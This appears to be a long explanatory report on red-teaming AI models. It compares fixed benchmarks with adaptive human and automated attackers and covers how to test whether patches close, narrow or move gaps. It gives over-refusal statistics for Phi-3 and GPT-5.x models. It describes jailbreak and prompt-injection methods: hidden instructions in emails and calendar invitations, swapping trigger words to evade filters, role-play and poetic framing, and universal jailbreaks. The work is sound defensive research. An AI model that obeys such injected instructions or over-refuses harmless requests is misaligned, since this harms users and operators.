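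The participants made 82 attempts and rated 52 as successful, 16 as unsuccessful and 14 as too ambiguous to judge. Their prompts averaged only 17 words, so the attacks did not depend on technical skill. The study shows that people can turn experience of discrimination into tests. But the participants rated their own attacks and the study had no comparison group of outsiders, so it doesn't show that their tests were better than an outsider's would have been.

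Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did. This does not show which group was right, but a company that asked only outsiders would not learn that the two groups disagreed.

Participants' distress rose sharply during the session, and they came away thinking that others valued their group less, although their individual self-esteem did not change significantly. Five of the 20 had reactions that worried the researchers, who had already excluded applicants with signs of trauma. Even so, 14 participants said that 45 minutes was too short, and some found a sense of purpose in protecting other people from the same treatment. A company that wants this kind of knowledge has to plan for the harm that collecting it can do to participants.

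### When models know as much as the experts

Microsoft's advice to use specialists dates from 2025, and Chang and colleagues tested models that are now old. The strongest models of late 2026 match or beat specialists on many tests of knowledge. If knowledge were all specialists contributed, a company could use a second model instead.

An automated judge can probably do some kinds of judging in place of people. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) audited the mental health treatments that chatbots recommend. Human coders and an automated judge read the same responses and recorded whether the chatbot had advised against each treatment. The coders agreed with each other at 0.84, on a scale like the one above, and the judge agreed with them at 0.83. When choosing among four possible stances, the judge agreed with the coders slightly better than they agreed with each other, at 0.67 compared with 0.61. But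 working out what a chatbot recommended is a careful reading task, which is easier than deciding whether the recommendation was wise.

In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), ten clinicians assessed whether chatbots had responded safely in 30 conversations about adolescents' mental health, with three clinicians rating each conversation. The researchers used the ratings to choose between Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol as the automated judge. At least two of the three clinicians gave the same answer in 612 of 658 cases, but agreement among all three was only 0.55. The researchers attribute the disagreement to real differences in clinical judgement about when a safety criterion applies.

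Professionals can disagree most on the questions that need the most expertise. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), two clinicians scored an AI tool that helps patients judge how urgently they need care. They gave identical scores for medical jargon 90% of the time but for diagnostic accuracy 25% of the time, although most of their diagnostic scores were within one point of each other on a six-point scale.

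When two medical opinions are both defensible, someone has to choose which one a product should follow. Giving an automated judge more medical knowledge will not settle that choice, and a company would have trouble justifying a choice that no clinician had made. A model used as a judge may also have learned the same mistake as the model it is judging.

Ahmad and colleagues warn that as models reason about harder subjects, people will need more knowledge to assess the risk in the models' outputs. The scientists who tested o1-preview could see that a hazard warning was missing, but fewer people could find a subtle flaw in a protocol at the forefront of a field. A strong model might find it first.

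AI models also now do much of the work of running tests. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), they played vulnerable users in 810 conversations with nine chatbots, and an automated judge scored the replies. Clinicians rated a sample of 375 exchanges to check the scores. Having people run and score that many conversations would be expensive, and *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a paper on chatbots and mental health, gives cost as the main drawback of human red-teaming.

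The audit still depended on its design, which specified five kinds of vulnerability, such as depression and mania, and six things a user might want from the chatbot. It did not cover users with eating disorders, for example. Feffer and colleagues argue that people also continue to shape the results of automated attackers through the instructions they write. Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues (2026) organised a workshop, *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation*, around this division of labour between people and automated tests. Its proposals include libraries of scenarios and methods for checking automated tests against expert judgement.

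A current model could also suggest vulnerabilities to include, and would probably think of many that a clinician would list. Its advantage is smaller when the useful knowledge is about a particular place or job. The chatbot that the Korean tutor attacked must have learned something about the prejudice to be able to play a scornful parent. The tutor contributed by suspecting that such conversations take place and knowing that people could lose work because of them. To test this directly, researchers could give a current model the same brief and 45 minutes, then ask graduates of regional universities to judge both sets of attacks without knowing who wrote them.

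## Why a defence can pass a fixed test and fail against people

Suppose the company with the email assistant patches it until almost none of the 200 emails in its benchmark can make the assistant forward a document. The engineers now know how well the assistant handles those 200 emails, but a thief can write new ones and needs only one to work.

### Average and worst case

Let *p*(*a*) be the probability that attack *a* succeeds against the defended system. A benchmark with a fixed set *F* of *n* attacks estimates the average:

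average = (1/*n*) × Σ *p*(*a*), summed over the attacks in *F*

An adaptive attacker studies how a defence responds and changes method accordingly. This attacker is looking for the maximum:

worst case = max *p*(*a*), taken over the attacks in *R*

*R* contains every attack this attacker can reach with the knowledge, access, skill and time they have. If the attacker knows the published attacks, *R* includes *F*, so the worst case over *R* is at least as high as the average over *F*. The benchmark sets no limit on how much higher it can be.

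Say that 199 of the 200 emails never work and one works half the time. The average success rate is 0.5/200, or 0.25%, but someone who tries them all and keeps the best one has an attack that works 50% of the time. Then a tester hides the instruction in a calendar invitation, which the benchmark doesn't include, and the attack works 80% of the time. The worst-case success rate is now at least 80%, while the benchmark average is still 0.25%. Even if the company adds the invitation to the benchmark, the average rises only to 1.3/201, or about 0.65%.

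No one can search all of *R*, so testers can show that the worst case is at least 80% but can't rule out that it is higher.

Attackers can also try the same attack many times. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that an attack with a 1% success rate has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. They discuss a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89%, counting the best of 392 responses to each request, and another scored 31%, counting a single response. In their own experiment, they asked Llama 2, an older model, 160 supposedly harmful questions 50 times each, with no jailbreak and the randomness turned up. They got at least one successful response for 83% of the questions.

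Known attacks are a particularly poor guide to the worst case once developers have seen them. Researchers usually publish an attack because it worked on an earlier model. Developers can then train the next model on that attack, or adjust a filter until it blocks the attack, without making similar attacks harder.

### Li and colleagues try longer conversations

In 2024, researchers mostly tested jailbreak defences with automated, single-message attacks. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) instead let experienced red-teamers send multiple messages in a chat. The testers tried to get four defended versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to comply with 240 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. Each tester had up to 30 minutes per request and could not see inside the model. If the first tester only partly succeeded, a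 second started from scratch, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected the result. An attack counted as successful only if a human reviewer confirmed it and GPT-4o then also classified it as successful.

The researchers also ran six automated attacks and counted a request as broken if any of the six worked.

| Defence | Requests broken by people | Requests broken by any of six automated attacks |
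|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% (its developers' own figure) |

According to the paper's summary, human attackers succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences whose reported attack success rates were in single digits. That fits LAT and CYGNET well, but the human success rate against RR was below 70%, and DERTA was already weak, since one automated attack broke it on 35% of the requests.

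The testers' comments show how they adapted. RR makes a model produce gibberish when it starts to generate something harmful. One tester asked harmless questions to find out which words set this off, then replaced those words with invented ones. Another found that a trick they had relied on against CYGNET was almost useless against LAT, and had to come up with something else. A benchmark built from that trick would have made LAT look much stronger than CYGNET, although people broke LAT slightly more often.

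About 92% of the successful HarmBench attacks took more than one message. The researchers collected 537 successful jailbreaks containing 2,912 prompts, including some against a model that had supposedly "unlearned" hazardous biology. On 43 questions about that subject, people's success rate was 25.6 percentage points higher than the automated attacks' combined rate. The testers, however, had no technical background in biosecurity and found this task harder than the others.

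Li and colleagues warn against treating their results as a direct comparison between people and machines. People could hold a conversation, while the automated attacks got one message, but two of the automated attacks could use the model's internal numbers, which people could not see. Human testing also cost far more. Still, the experiment shows that single-message tests had left out a large part of *R*. Cisco, which sells AI security products, reports a similar mismatch in more recent models in *Proprietary Problems* (2026). Success rates for single-message attacks and longer conversations differed by up to 55 percentage points, and the longer conversations were not always more successful.

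### Nasr and colleagues attack twelve defences

A year later, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations took on twelve published defences. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) sort the defences into four families:

- **Prompting.** Spotlighting marks the trusted text so that the model pays more attention to it. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after any untrusted text. RPO adds wording that an algorithm has tuned to resist jailbreaks.
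- **Training.** Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- **Filtering.** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are classifiers that look for attacks.
- **Secret knowledge.** Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a hidden key and treats failure as a sign that the input has hijacked it. MELON runs an agent a second time without the user's request and suspects an attack if the agent takes the same actions anyway.

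The automated attacks all followed the same loop. A program proposed attacks, scored the system's responses, kept the most promising attacks and used them to write the next batch. In one version, which the researchers call search, a language model rewrote earlier attempts. In another, reinforcement learning trained the attacking model itself. The researchers also gave this model the methods section of the paper describing the defence. For each defence, they chose the method they expected to work best and allowed it plenty of computing power.

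Adaptive attacks got past RPO in 98% of cases, and past Circuit Breakers and StruQ every time. Against MetaSecAlign, the success rate rose from 2% with a fixed attack to 96% with an adaptive one. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker could make the model do a task other than the one it was given with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

The researchers tested the remaining defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles tasks such as email and travel booking while reading text that may contain a prompt injection. The next table shows the share of scenarios in which the attack worked. The fixed attack is a standard template that comes with AgentDojo, and the search had up to 800 tries per scenario.

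| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
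| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. A developer who added any of these defences to GPT-5 Mini could have truthfully reported an attack success rate of zero, even though the defence didn't cause that result.

The paper reports success rates above 90% against most defences, but there are exceptions. The search succeeded only 71% of the time against PIGuard on Gemini, and GPT-5 Mini was harder to attack throughout. Nasr and colleagues believe a bigger search budget would also break GPT-5 Mini, but they did not show this. With PIGuard on, the share of ordinary tasks Gemini completed fell from 74% to 39%. Many of the successful injections read like routine office notes, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block real notes.

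Security researchers usually argue that a defence should hold even if the attacker knows how it works, a principle that goes back to the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs. This is their reply to the objection that these attackers had unrealistic advantages, such as access to a filter's confidence score, which a company would normally keep private. Knowledge of the design made attacks on MELON more successful. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without information about MELON's design. With that information, it generated injections that behaved differently in the two runs and succeeded in 95%.

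The paper does not show that every known defence fails, because the researchers left out systems that set an agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text. The attacks would have been certain to fail against these systems in most of the chosen scenarios. Such systems suit only some tasks, since an assistant that must read an email to find out what to do next cannot plan everything beforehand.

### What the contest's success rates mean

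Nasr and colleagues also held an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants wrote text that an agent would come across while working, then watched its reasoning and actions. The organisers hid the models' names and did not tell contestants that some versions had a defence. Contestants still broke every scenario they tried, including all 29 that the search attempted.

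For five of the defences, the paper compares the share of submissions that succeeded with and without the defence, on six models each. Oddly, the share was higher with the defence in 17 of the 30 comparisons, lower in 10 and the same in 3. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, 23.8% of submissions succeeded with PromptGuard in place, compared with 9.3% without it, and 43.7% succeeded with Spotlighting, compared with 28.8% without it.

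PromptGuard probably did not make Gemini easier to attack. It is a filter that either stops an injection or lets it through, and it has no obvious way to make the same injection work better. More likely, people submitted different attacks to the two versions.

A successful attack earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in it, and the shortest successful attack on each challenge won $200. Someone who had found an attack that worked therefore had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions of it.

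A contestant might break the undefended agent on her tenth try and move on, which gives her a success rate of 10%. Against the defended agent, she might need 40 tries, then get interested in the prize and submit 60 shortened versions of the successful attack, half of which work. Her success rate is now 31%, about three times as high, even though her first success took four times as many tries.

The rates also depend on the contestants' skill. A few experts can raise the rate on one challenge, while beginners, or somebody submitting junk with a script, can lower it on another. Contestants may also have used what they learned from the undefended version against the defended one. The organisers did not assign people to versions at random or hold the number of attempts equal, so the rates reflect both the strength of the defence and the habits of the people who took part. Running the same submissions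 against both versions would remove that problem, but the submissions would then be a fixed test.

In the tables, two settings of GPT-5 show a success rate of 0.0% with and without Protect AI's filter, although the paper says that contestants beat every challenge. Rounding or scoring may explain the discrepancy. In the contest, an attack counted only if the agent also finished the user's own task, but the paper's main results don't include that condition.

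How secure a model looks depends partly on whether organisers count successful attempts or the different harmful actions those attempts cause. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Only 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, the lowest rate of any model, but those successes covered 13 of the 37 harmful actions that contestants were trying to cause. At the other extreme, 8.5% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded, and they covered all 37.

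Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable in this contest, because contestants saw the models under random names and most models faced a similar number of people. But Dziemian and colleagues warn that uneven effort makes the rates unsuitable as a measure of security in real use.

### What fixed tests do well

The email company should keep its benchmark. If last year's published attacks still work, the company has a serious problem and can find that out without hiring anybody. It can also use the benchmark to compare versions and to check overnight whether a new patch has undone an old one. When two products are tested on identical inputs, a difference in their scores can't come from one having attracted better attackers.

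Human red-teaming is hard to reproduce, as Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Automated adaptive attacks are often no easier to reproduce. Fearing misuse, most researchers don't release their code or attacking models, so others can't run the same attacks on later models, as Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*.

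For some threats, the average is also the more useful number. Many people who attempt a jailbreak paste in one they found online. A filter that stops most of these attempts is worth having even if an expert can beat it, and Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors have some practical value for this reason.

Test results still depend heavily on which attacks are used. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks from their contest on every model. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5, but attacks that had broken Opus succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. A benchmark made from attacks on weak models could therefore make a strong model look invulnerable. The organisers hope to run new contests every quarter to keep their test up to date.

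CAISI, the NIST centre that helped analyse the contest, recommends comparative benchmarks to help users choose between models, and contests to find out what determined attackers can do to models that already resist known attacks (*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*).

### Defences since 2025

Some researchers now test their own defences more rigorously. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) tests each defended model against a separate attacker trained against it. Other researchers limit their claims. *RAISED* (2026) presents a defence against fixed prompt injections only. Its developers also tried an adaptive attack, but in most cases the attacker had no successes to learn from. They did not count this as evidence of robustness, because the attack itself may have been weak.

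Defences still do worse against adaptive attacks than against fixed ones. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the two on a small model, Qwen3-4B. Averaged across the defences, the highest attack success rate was 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. Some of the defences that did best against fixed attacks let through up to 50% of the adaptive ones.

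The strongest models have become much harder to attack. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind report that fixed prompt injections stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. Attacks from the Gray Swan Arena, the platform that hosted the contest with 464 people, now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The researchers suggest that human red-teaming may be close to saturation, meaning it no longer finds much. But the success rate comes from replaying old human attacks on new models, which is itself a fixed test, and people free to study the new models might succeed more often.

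Kurakin and colleagues then built a stronger attacker, a group of 16 AI agents that share notes as they work. Gemini 4 Argon resisted it best, withstanding the first 150 tries in 87 of 100 scenarios and all 320 tries in 66. Three open models, including Kimi K3, held out in only one scenario each. When they used weaker Gemini models as attackers, Argon withstood 150 tries in all 100 scenarios, so a test with only those attackers would have revealed no failures.

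These figures may overstate the danger to users. The researchers switched off the filters that normally surround Gemini and asked for harmless actions, such as recording someone's blood pressure during a tutoring booking. A model might be more likely to refuse a request to send out a password.

Another approach is to have ordinary software check what the model does instead of relying on the model to protect itself. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a way to test such checks against an attacker who knows their rules. It leaves open whether these checks will hold up better than earlier defences.

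In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an adaptive attacker tried to extract secrets from nine differently defended systems. Every defence that depended on the model eventually failed. A filter in the application's own code, which checked each response before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. But secrets suit this kind of filter because a program can search a response for a known password. It would have more trouble recognising that a draft email reveals a contract's terms in different words.

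## How to tell whether a fix closed a gap or moved it

The email company's first patch had the classifier inspect drafts as well as forwarded messages. This fixed the leak a tester had reported, but a thief who wants the contract will use any route that works. The company needs four tests to find out what the patch achieved.

Testing a fix should start with replaying the attacks that prompted it, which takes little effort and shows whether the fix stops them. Testers should run each attack many times and include attacks that circulate in public.

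A variant test changes one feature of the known attacks at a time, such as the wording, the language or the type of file that carries the instruction. If only the translated versions get through, the engineers know that the patch doesn't cover those languages. Testers can also adapt attacks from other products. CAISI reports that some families of attack from the contest with 464 participants also worked on other models and tasks, possibly because the models share weaknesses in how they follow instructions.

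In the fresh-attack test, where people invent their own attacks, the company should record how much work each success takes, for example by counting new successful attacks per tester-hour. Finally, it should check for false positives by sending ordinary requests. Some of these should look like attacks, such as a real client asking for a copy of a contract.

The results point to one of three outcomes. A patch has closed the gap if the known attacks and their variants fail, and skilled testers with plenty of time find no other way to cause the same harm. It has narrowed the gap if people can still cause the harm but need much more work to do it. It has moved the gap if the reported attacks fail but another route to the same harm is about as easy as the old one was. In any of these cases, the patch may also over-block, meaning that it stops too many harmless requests. A patch can therefore make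 the assistant less useful without making it safer.

### An example with numbers

Suppose ten testers spend six hours each on the email assistant and find 50 different attacks that get a document to a stranger, or one for every 72 minutes of testing. The engineers retrain the classifier on all 50 and run the four tests.

| Test | Result after the patch |
|---|---|
| Replay of the 50 known attacks | 49 blocked (98%) |
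| The same attacks, reworded | 45 of 50 blocked |
| The same attacks, translated into Dutch | 40 of 50 blocked |
| The same attacks, moved into a calendar invitation | 4 of 50 blocked |
| Ten new testers, 60 hours in all | 45 new attacks found |
| 1,000 ordinary emails | 12 wrongly blocked, compared with 5 before |

If the company ran only the replay test, it could announce that it now blocks 98% of attacks. But the new testers found an attack every 80 minutes, which is almost as fast as before, and the small difference could easily be due to chance. The patch moved the gap to calendar invitations, which 41 of their 45 attacks used.

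The patch would have narrowed the gap if the new testers had found only five attacks, or one every 12 hours. If the classifier had blocked 300 of the ordinary emails, the company would have an over-blocking problem regardless of what the testers found.

The engineers should then run the 45 new attacks on the old version of the assistant. If they work there too, the calendar route was open before the patch, and the first testers had easier options. If they fail there, the patch created the weakness, and the engineers may want to withdraw it.

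The comparison is flawed because the second group of testers may have been better than the first. A fairer design would assign testers to the old or new version at random and not tell them which one they had.

### Four early experiments

Researchers were already repeating this cycle of attack and repair before ChatGPT. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, most of them at Facebook, wanted a classifier that could recognise offensive messages. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), they borrowed the idea from work on writing secure programs.

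The researchers began with a classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Crowdworkers tried to write messages that they considered offensive but the classifier marked as safe. Workers could earn up to five points, with two tries for each point. The researchers collected 1,000 successful messages, retrained the classifier on them and had the workers try again. From the second round on, a message had to fool both the original classifier and the newest one.

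The average score fell from 4.56 points in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third, so the repairs seemed to be working. The researchers then let workers attack the same classifier by adding a reply to an existing conversation, and the average rose to 2.89. In one conversation, a person who loves cooking tells someone who prefers reading that reading the menu doesn't count. That reply is rude only in context, and the classifier had been trained on single messages.

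The size of this rebound is uncertain because two of the paper's measures disagree. On the second measure, 18.3% of messages fooled both classifiers in the third round and 76.8% did in the conversation round. With two tries per point, 76.8% would imply an average score of about 4.7, not 2.89. By either measure, attacking became much easier when the format changed.

Dinan and colleagues also asked people to write 3,000 offensive messages without a classifier to beat, and trained a second series of classifiers on them. They tested both series on attacks held back from training, using a score out of 100 that combines how many offensive messages a classifier catches with how many of its warnings are correct. The people trying to beat the system had supplied examples that were missing from the ordinary offensive messages. On the third-round attacks, the classifier trained on all three rounds of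 attacks scored 59.9, while the one trained on the 3,000 ordinary messages scored 13.7.

On the original Wikipedia comments, the repairs raised the share of offensive comments that the classifier caught from 81.5% to 86.1%, but lowered the share of its warnings that were correct from 85.3% to 71.4%. This means the repaired classifier flagged roughly two and a half times as many harmless comments.

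Three years later, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measured how long people needed to find a failure in a classifier that filtered a story-writing model (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*). The model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, and the classifier was supposed to reject any continuation in which a character was injured. The researchers attacked the classifier in three ways and retrained it after each. Contractors first wrote attacks by hand, then a language model paraphrased those attacks, and finally contractors used a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements.

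Without the tool, contractors needed an average of 20 minutes to fool the original classifier and 44 minutes to fool the final one. With it, they needed 13 and 26 minutes. In the main comparison of the classifiers, the researchers randomly assigned contractors to a classifier each day and did not tell them which one it was, so differences in the testers' skill or experience are unlikely to explain the difference in times.

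An ordinary test did not show the improvement. The researchers ran the original classifier and the three retrained ones on 100,033 story excerpts that nobody had written as attacks. The excerpts contained 2,447 injuries, and each classifier missed two or three of them.

Doubling the time an attack took narrowed the gap but did not close it, since a contractor could still find a failure in under an hour. The remaining failures seemed milder, though this rests on one researcher's ratings of ten examples per classifier. When the researchers used the tool themselves, they found more blatant failures than the contractors had, partly because they searched differently. The measured time therefore depends on the attacker as well as the classifier.

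Each classifier rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations because the researchers had set them to be very strict. This hardly affected the stories, since the model could keep writing new sentences until one passed. A company with an email assistant could not accept having a quarter of its customers' harmless replies rejected.

Meta applied a similar measure to a model it planned to release. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta had more than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and civil rights, attack successive versions over several months, and it used the conversations to train later ones. On the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, the number of prompts that produced a violation fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per person per hour.

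Meta also ran replay tests, in which each new version rejected, on average, 90% of the prompts that had caused violations in earlier exercises. Meta was training on data from those exercises, so the high figure is unsurprising. The hourly rate is a better measure of how the model handles attacks it had not seen. But that rate can also fall because testers run out of ideas, so Redwood's random assignment gives stronger evidence.

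Microsoft called its version a "break-fix" cycle. One team trained the Phi-3 models for safety and chose promising versions. A separate red team attacked those versions, and its findings shaped the next round of training. The red team imitated both a typical user who asks directly for something harmful and a moderately skilled attacker who uses public jailbreaks or gradually steers a long conversation.

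*Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) reports that after several rounds, the models produced on average 75% less harmful content in response to a set of the red team's own prompts. This is closer to a replay test than a fresh-attack test. It shows that the training dealt with much of what the red team had found, but not how long a new attacker would need to elicit harmful content.

The paper also measured refusals on a public benchmark with 200 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones. Phi-3-small refused 96.5% of the harmful requests but also 26.4% of the harmless ones. Phi-3-medium refused 79.0% and 12.4%, respectively. Microsoft describes this as a trade-off between safety and helpfulness, but the trade-off is much smaller for some models. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model refused 81.5% of the harmful requests and only 2.4% of the harmless ones.

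### Why patches move gaps

A fix may respond to an attack's wording instead of its meaning. When Dinan and colleagues asked people for offensive messages, 18.2% of the messages contained profanity. When workers tried to get offensive messages past a classifier, the figure never exceeded 2.6%, so a classifier that had learned a list of bad words had few to detect. The workers instead used negation and figures of speech, such as comparing people to snakes hiding in the grass. By the third round, 9.8% of the attacks contained the word "not", compared with 2.8% of the ordinary offensive messages.

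*Llama 2* describes similar behaviour in a chatbot. Testers found that early versions would refuse a direct request but often comply if the same request came as a song or poem, or in cheerful, encouraging language. Some slightly later versions said that the content was inappropriate and then provided it anyway. A scoring rule based on refusal phrases would have counted those replies as safe, but Meta's testers read the full replies, and Meta corrected the problem in later versions.

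The weakness may also lie in a language or format the fix did not cover. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the model could produce violations in less widely used languages because it had little safety training in them. Multi-turn conversations also led to violations in many early versions. A variant test can check for both problems if someone thinks to include them.

Refusals in Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models carried over well from English to the three other languages the company's red team tried. But according to *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training*, one of these models produced sexual and violent content, fake news and hate speech in every language, including English, when fluent speakers tried role-play over several messages. If Microsoft had tested only translations of its old prompts, the safety training would have looked much more complete than it was.

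More training examples may not help if the guardrail doesn't receive the relevant information. In the conversation round, Dinan and colleagues compared a classifier given only the final message, which scored 59.0 on their 100-point scale, with one also given the earlier messages, which scored 66.4. In the email example, if the company's software never sends calendar invitations to the classifier, no amount of retraining will make it block them.

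A fix can also create a new weakness. For example, engineers might add a program that opens attachments so the classifier can read them, and an attacker might find a flaw in that program. Changes made for other reasons carry risks too. While testing the Phi-3 models, Bullwinkel and colleagues found that larger versions were generally better at following instructions, which may also make them easier to jailbreak. Switching an assistant to a more capable model is therefore a reason to repeat the tests, even if the guardrails haven't changed.

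The early experiments suggest, though, that most of the failures people find after a repair were there before it. Ziegler and colleagues took the attacks that had fooled their final classifier and tried them on their earlier classifiers, where they worked almost as well. Dinan and colleagues found that only 0.6% to 1.4% of messages fooled the newest classifier but not the original. Their result is weaker evidence because workers earned points only for fooling both classifiers, so they had no reason to look for flaws unique to the newest one. Both teams were also retraining a classifier, which is a simpler repair than adding a new component to a product.

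### What to tell the testers

A company should tell testers which failure its patch addresses, what the engineers changed and what counts as the same harm. In the email example, testers should know that the classifier now reads drafts, and that any route by which a stranger gets a document counts. Real attackers get no such briefing, but they may have months to work out how a guardrail behaves, while a tester may have a week. If testers spend that week rediscovering the design and then fail, the company may think the patch is strong when the testers just didn't know enough about it.

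A description of the patch can also narrow testers' search. Someone who has read three pages about drafts may spend all her time on drafts and never open the calendar. A second group of testers could receive only the harm to look for. Testers who know how the patch works will also recognise which version they have, so a blind comparison of the old and new versions needs people who haven't read about it.

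The report should state what each group knew. Testers who broke the system using its design documents might have done so much faster than an outsider could. If testers failed without those documents, an outsider who learns the design might still succeed.

### Government institutes retest OpenAI's products

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) is probably the most detailed public account of repeated attack and repair with outside testers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. AISI attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked again. The two teams met about once a week.

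AISI was looking for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get past a guardrail for most or all of the requests it should block. OpenAI gave the testers unreleased prototypes, internal policy guidance and versions of the models with some guardrails removed. They could also read the reasoning that OpenAI's monitoring models wrote while judging a conversation, so they could see why an attack had failed. OpenAI switched off individual protections so that the testers could test the others separately, and stopped its systems from banning their accounts.

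AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product's engineering, some by correcting how it enforced its policies, and some by training its classifiers further. It also tested its monitoring system against the universal jailbreaks AISI had found by hand or with automated attacks.

Testing the whole product was especially useful. AISI found configurations that let harmful material enter or leave the system without triggering moderation. Testing a classifier alone would not have revealed this, because the classifier might have judged the material correctly if it had received it.

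By the end, AISI considered the full system substantially stronger. AISI could still find universal jailbreaks, but they required sophisticated techniques, and developing them set off many moderation flags. A real attacker would probably have lost the account before finishing. The repairs narrowed the gap by the definitions above, but readers can't judge by how much because OpenAI published no success rates or hours for each round.

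In July 2025 CAISI, the US institute, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites and software for a user. It used ChatGPT Agent to help find them. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have taken control of the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonated the user on other websites where they had logged in. CAISI at first thought that the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. But when it combined the flaws with a prompt injection, the full attack worked about half the time.

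OpenAI fixed both flaws within one business day, but its account does not mention a retest, so it doesn't show whether a variant would have worked after the fix. This matters because a flaw that seems harmless behind one protection, as CAISI first thought here, can become dangerous when someone finds a way around that protection.

Both institutes also tested several versions of Anthropic's classifiers, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that for certain kinds of harmful request, the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart differed by a factor of 40. The institute has still found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested.

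### Retesting in 2026

Retesting can fail for mundane reasons. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, AISI developed a universal jailbreak in six hours of expert work. It produced forbidden answers to every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model worked as an agent. According to the model's system card, OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not check whether the final ones worked because the version it received had a configuration problem.

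Other outside testers did check later versions against jailbreak strategies that had worked earlier. The final version blocked every serious cybersecurity jailbreak they had found and confirmed. This replay test was worth running, but it could not measure how long an expert would now need to find a new universal jailbreak, which AISI had been unable to test.

Penligent, a security company, reports from the system card for the next model, GPT-5.6, that AISI found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of testing before release, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced the attacks and took measures against them, but AISI expected further red-teaming to find similar methods.

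The same system card includes a check for false positives, in which OpenAI tested successive models on both dangerous and harmless biology requests. The table converts OpenAI's scores into failure rates, which cover the models' own behaviour and not the separate filters around them.

| Model | Unsafe answers to the most dangerous requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10.0% | 15.2% |
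| GPT-5.4 | 3.9% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.2% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.7% | 1.1% |

GPT-5.4 gave clearly fewer unsafe answers, but its wrongful refusals doubled. A test that counted only unsafe answers would have missed this, though a biology student would have noticed it immediately. GPT-5.5 kept nearly all of the safety gain while refusing far fewer harmless requests. GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly less safe, as OpenAI acknowledges, but it almost stopped refusing harmless requests. Whether this tradeoff was worthwhile depends partly on how many of the extra unsafe answers the filters catch.

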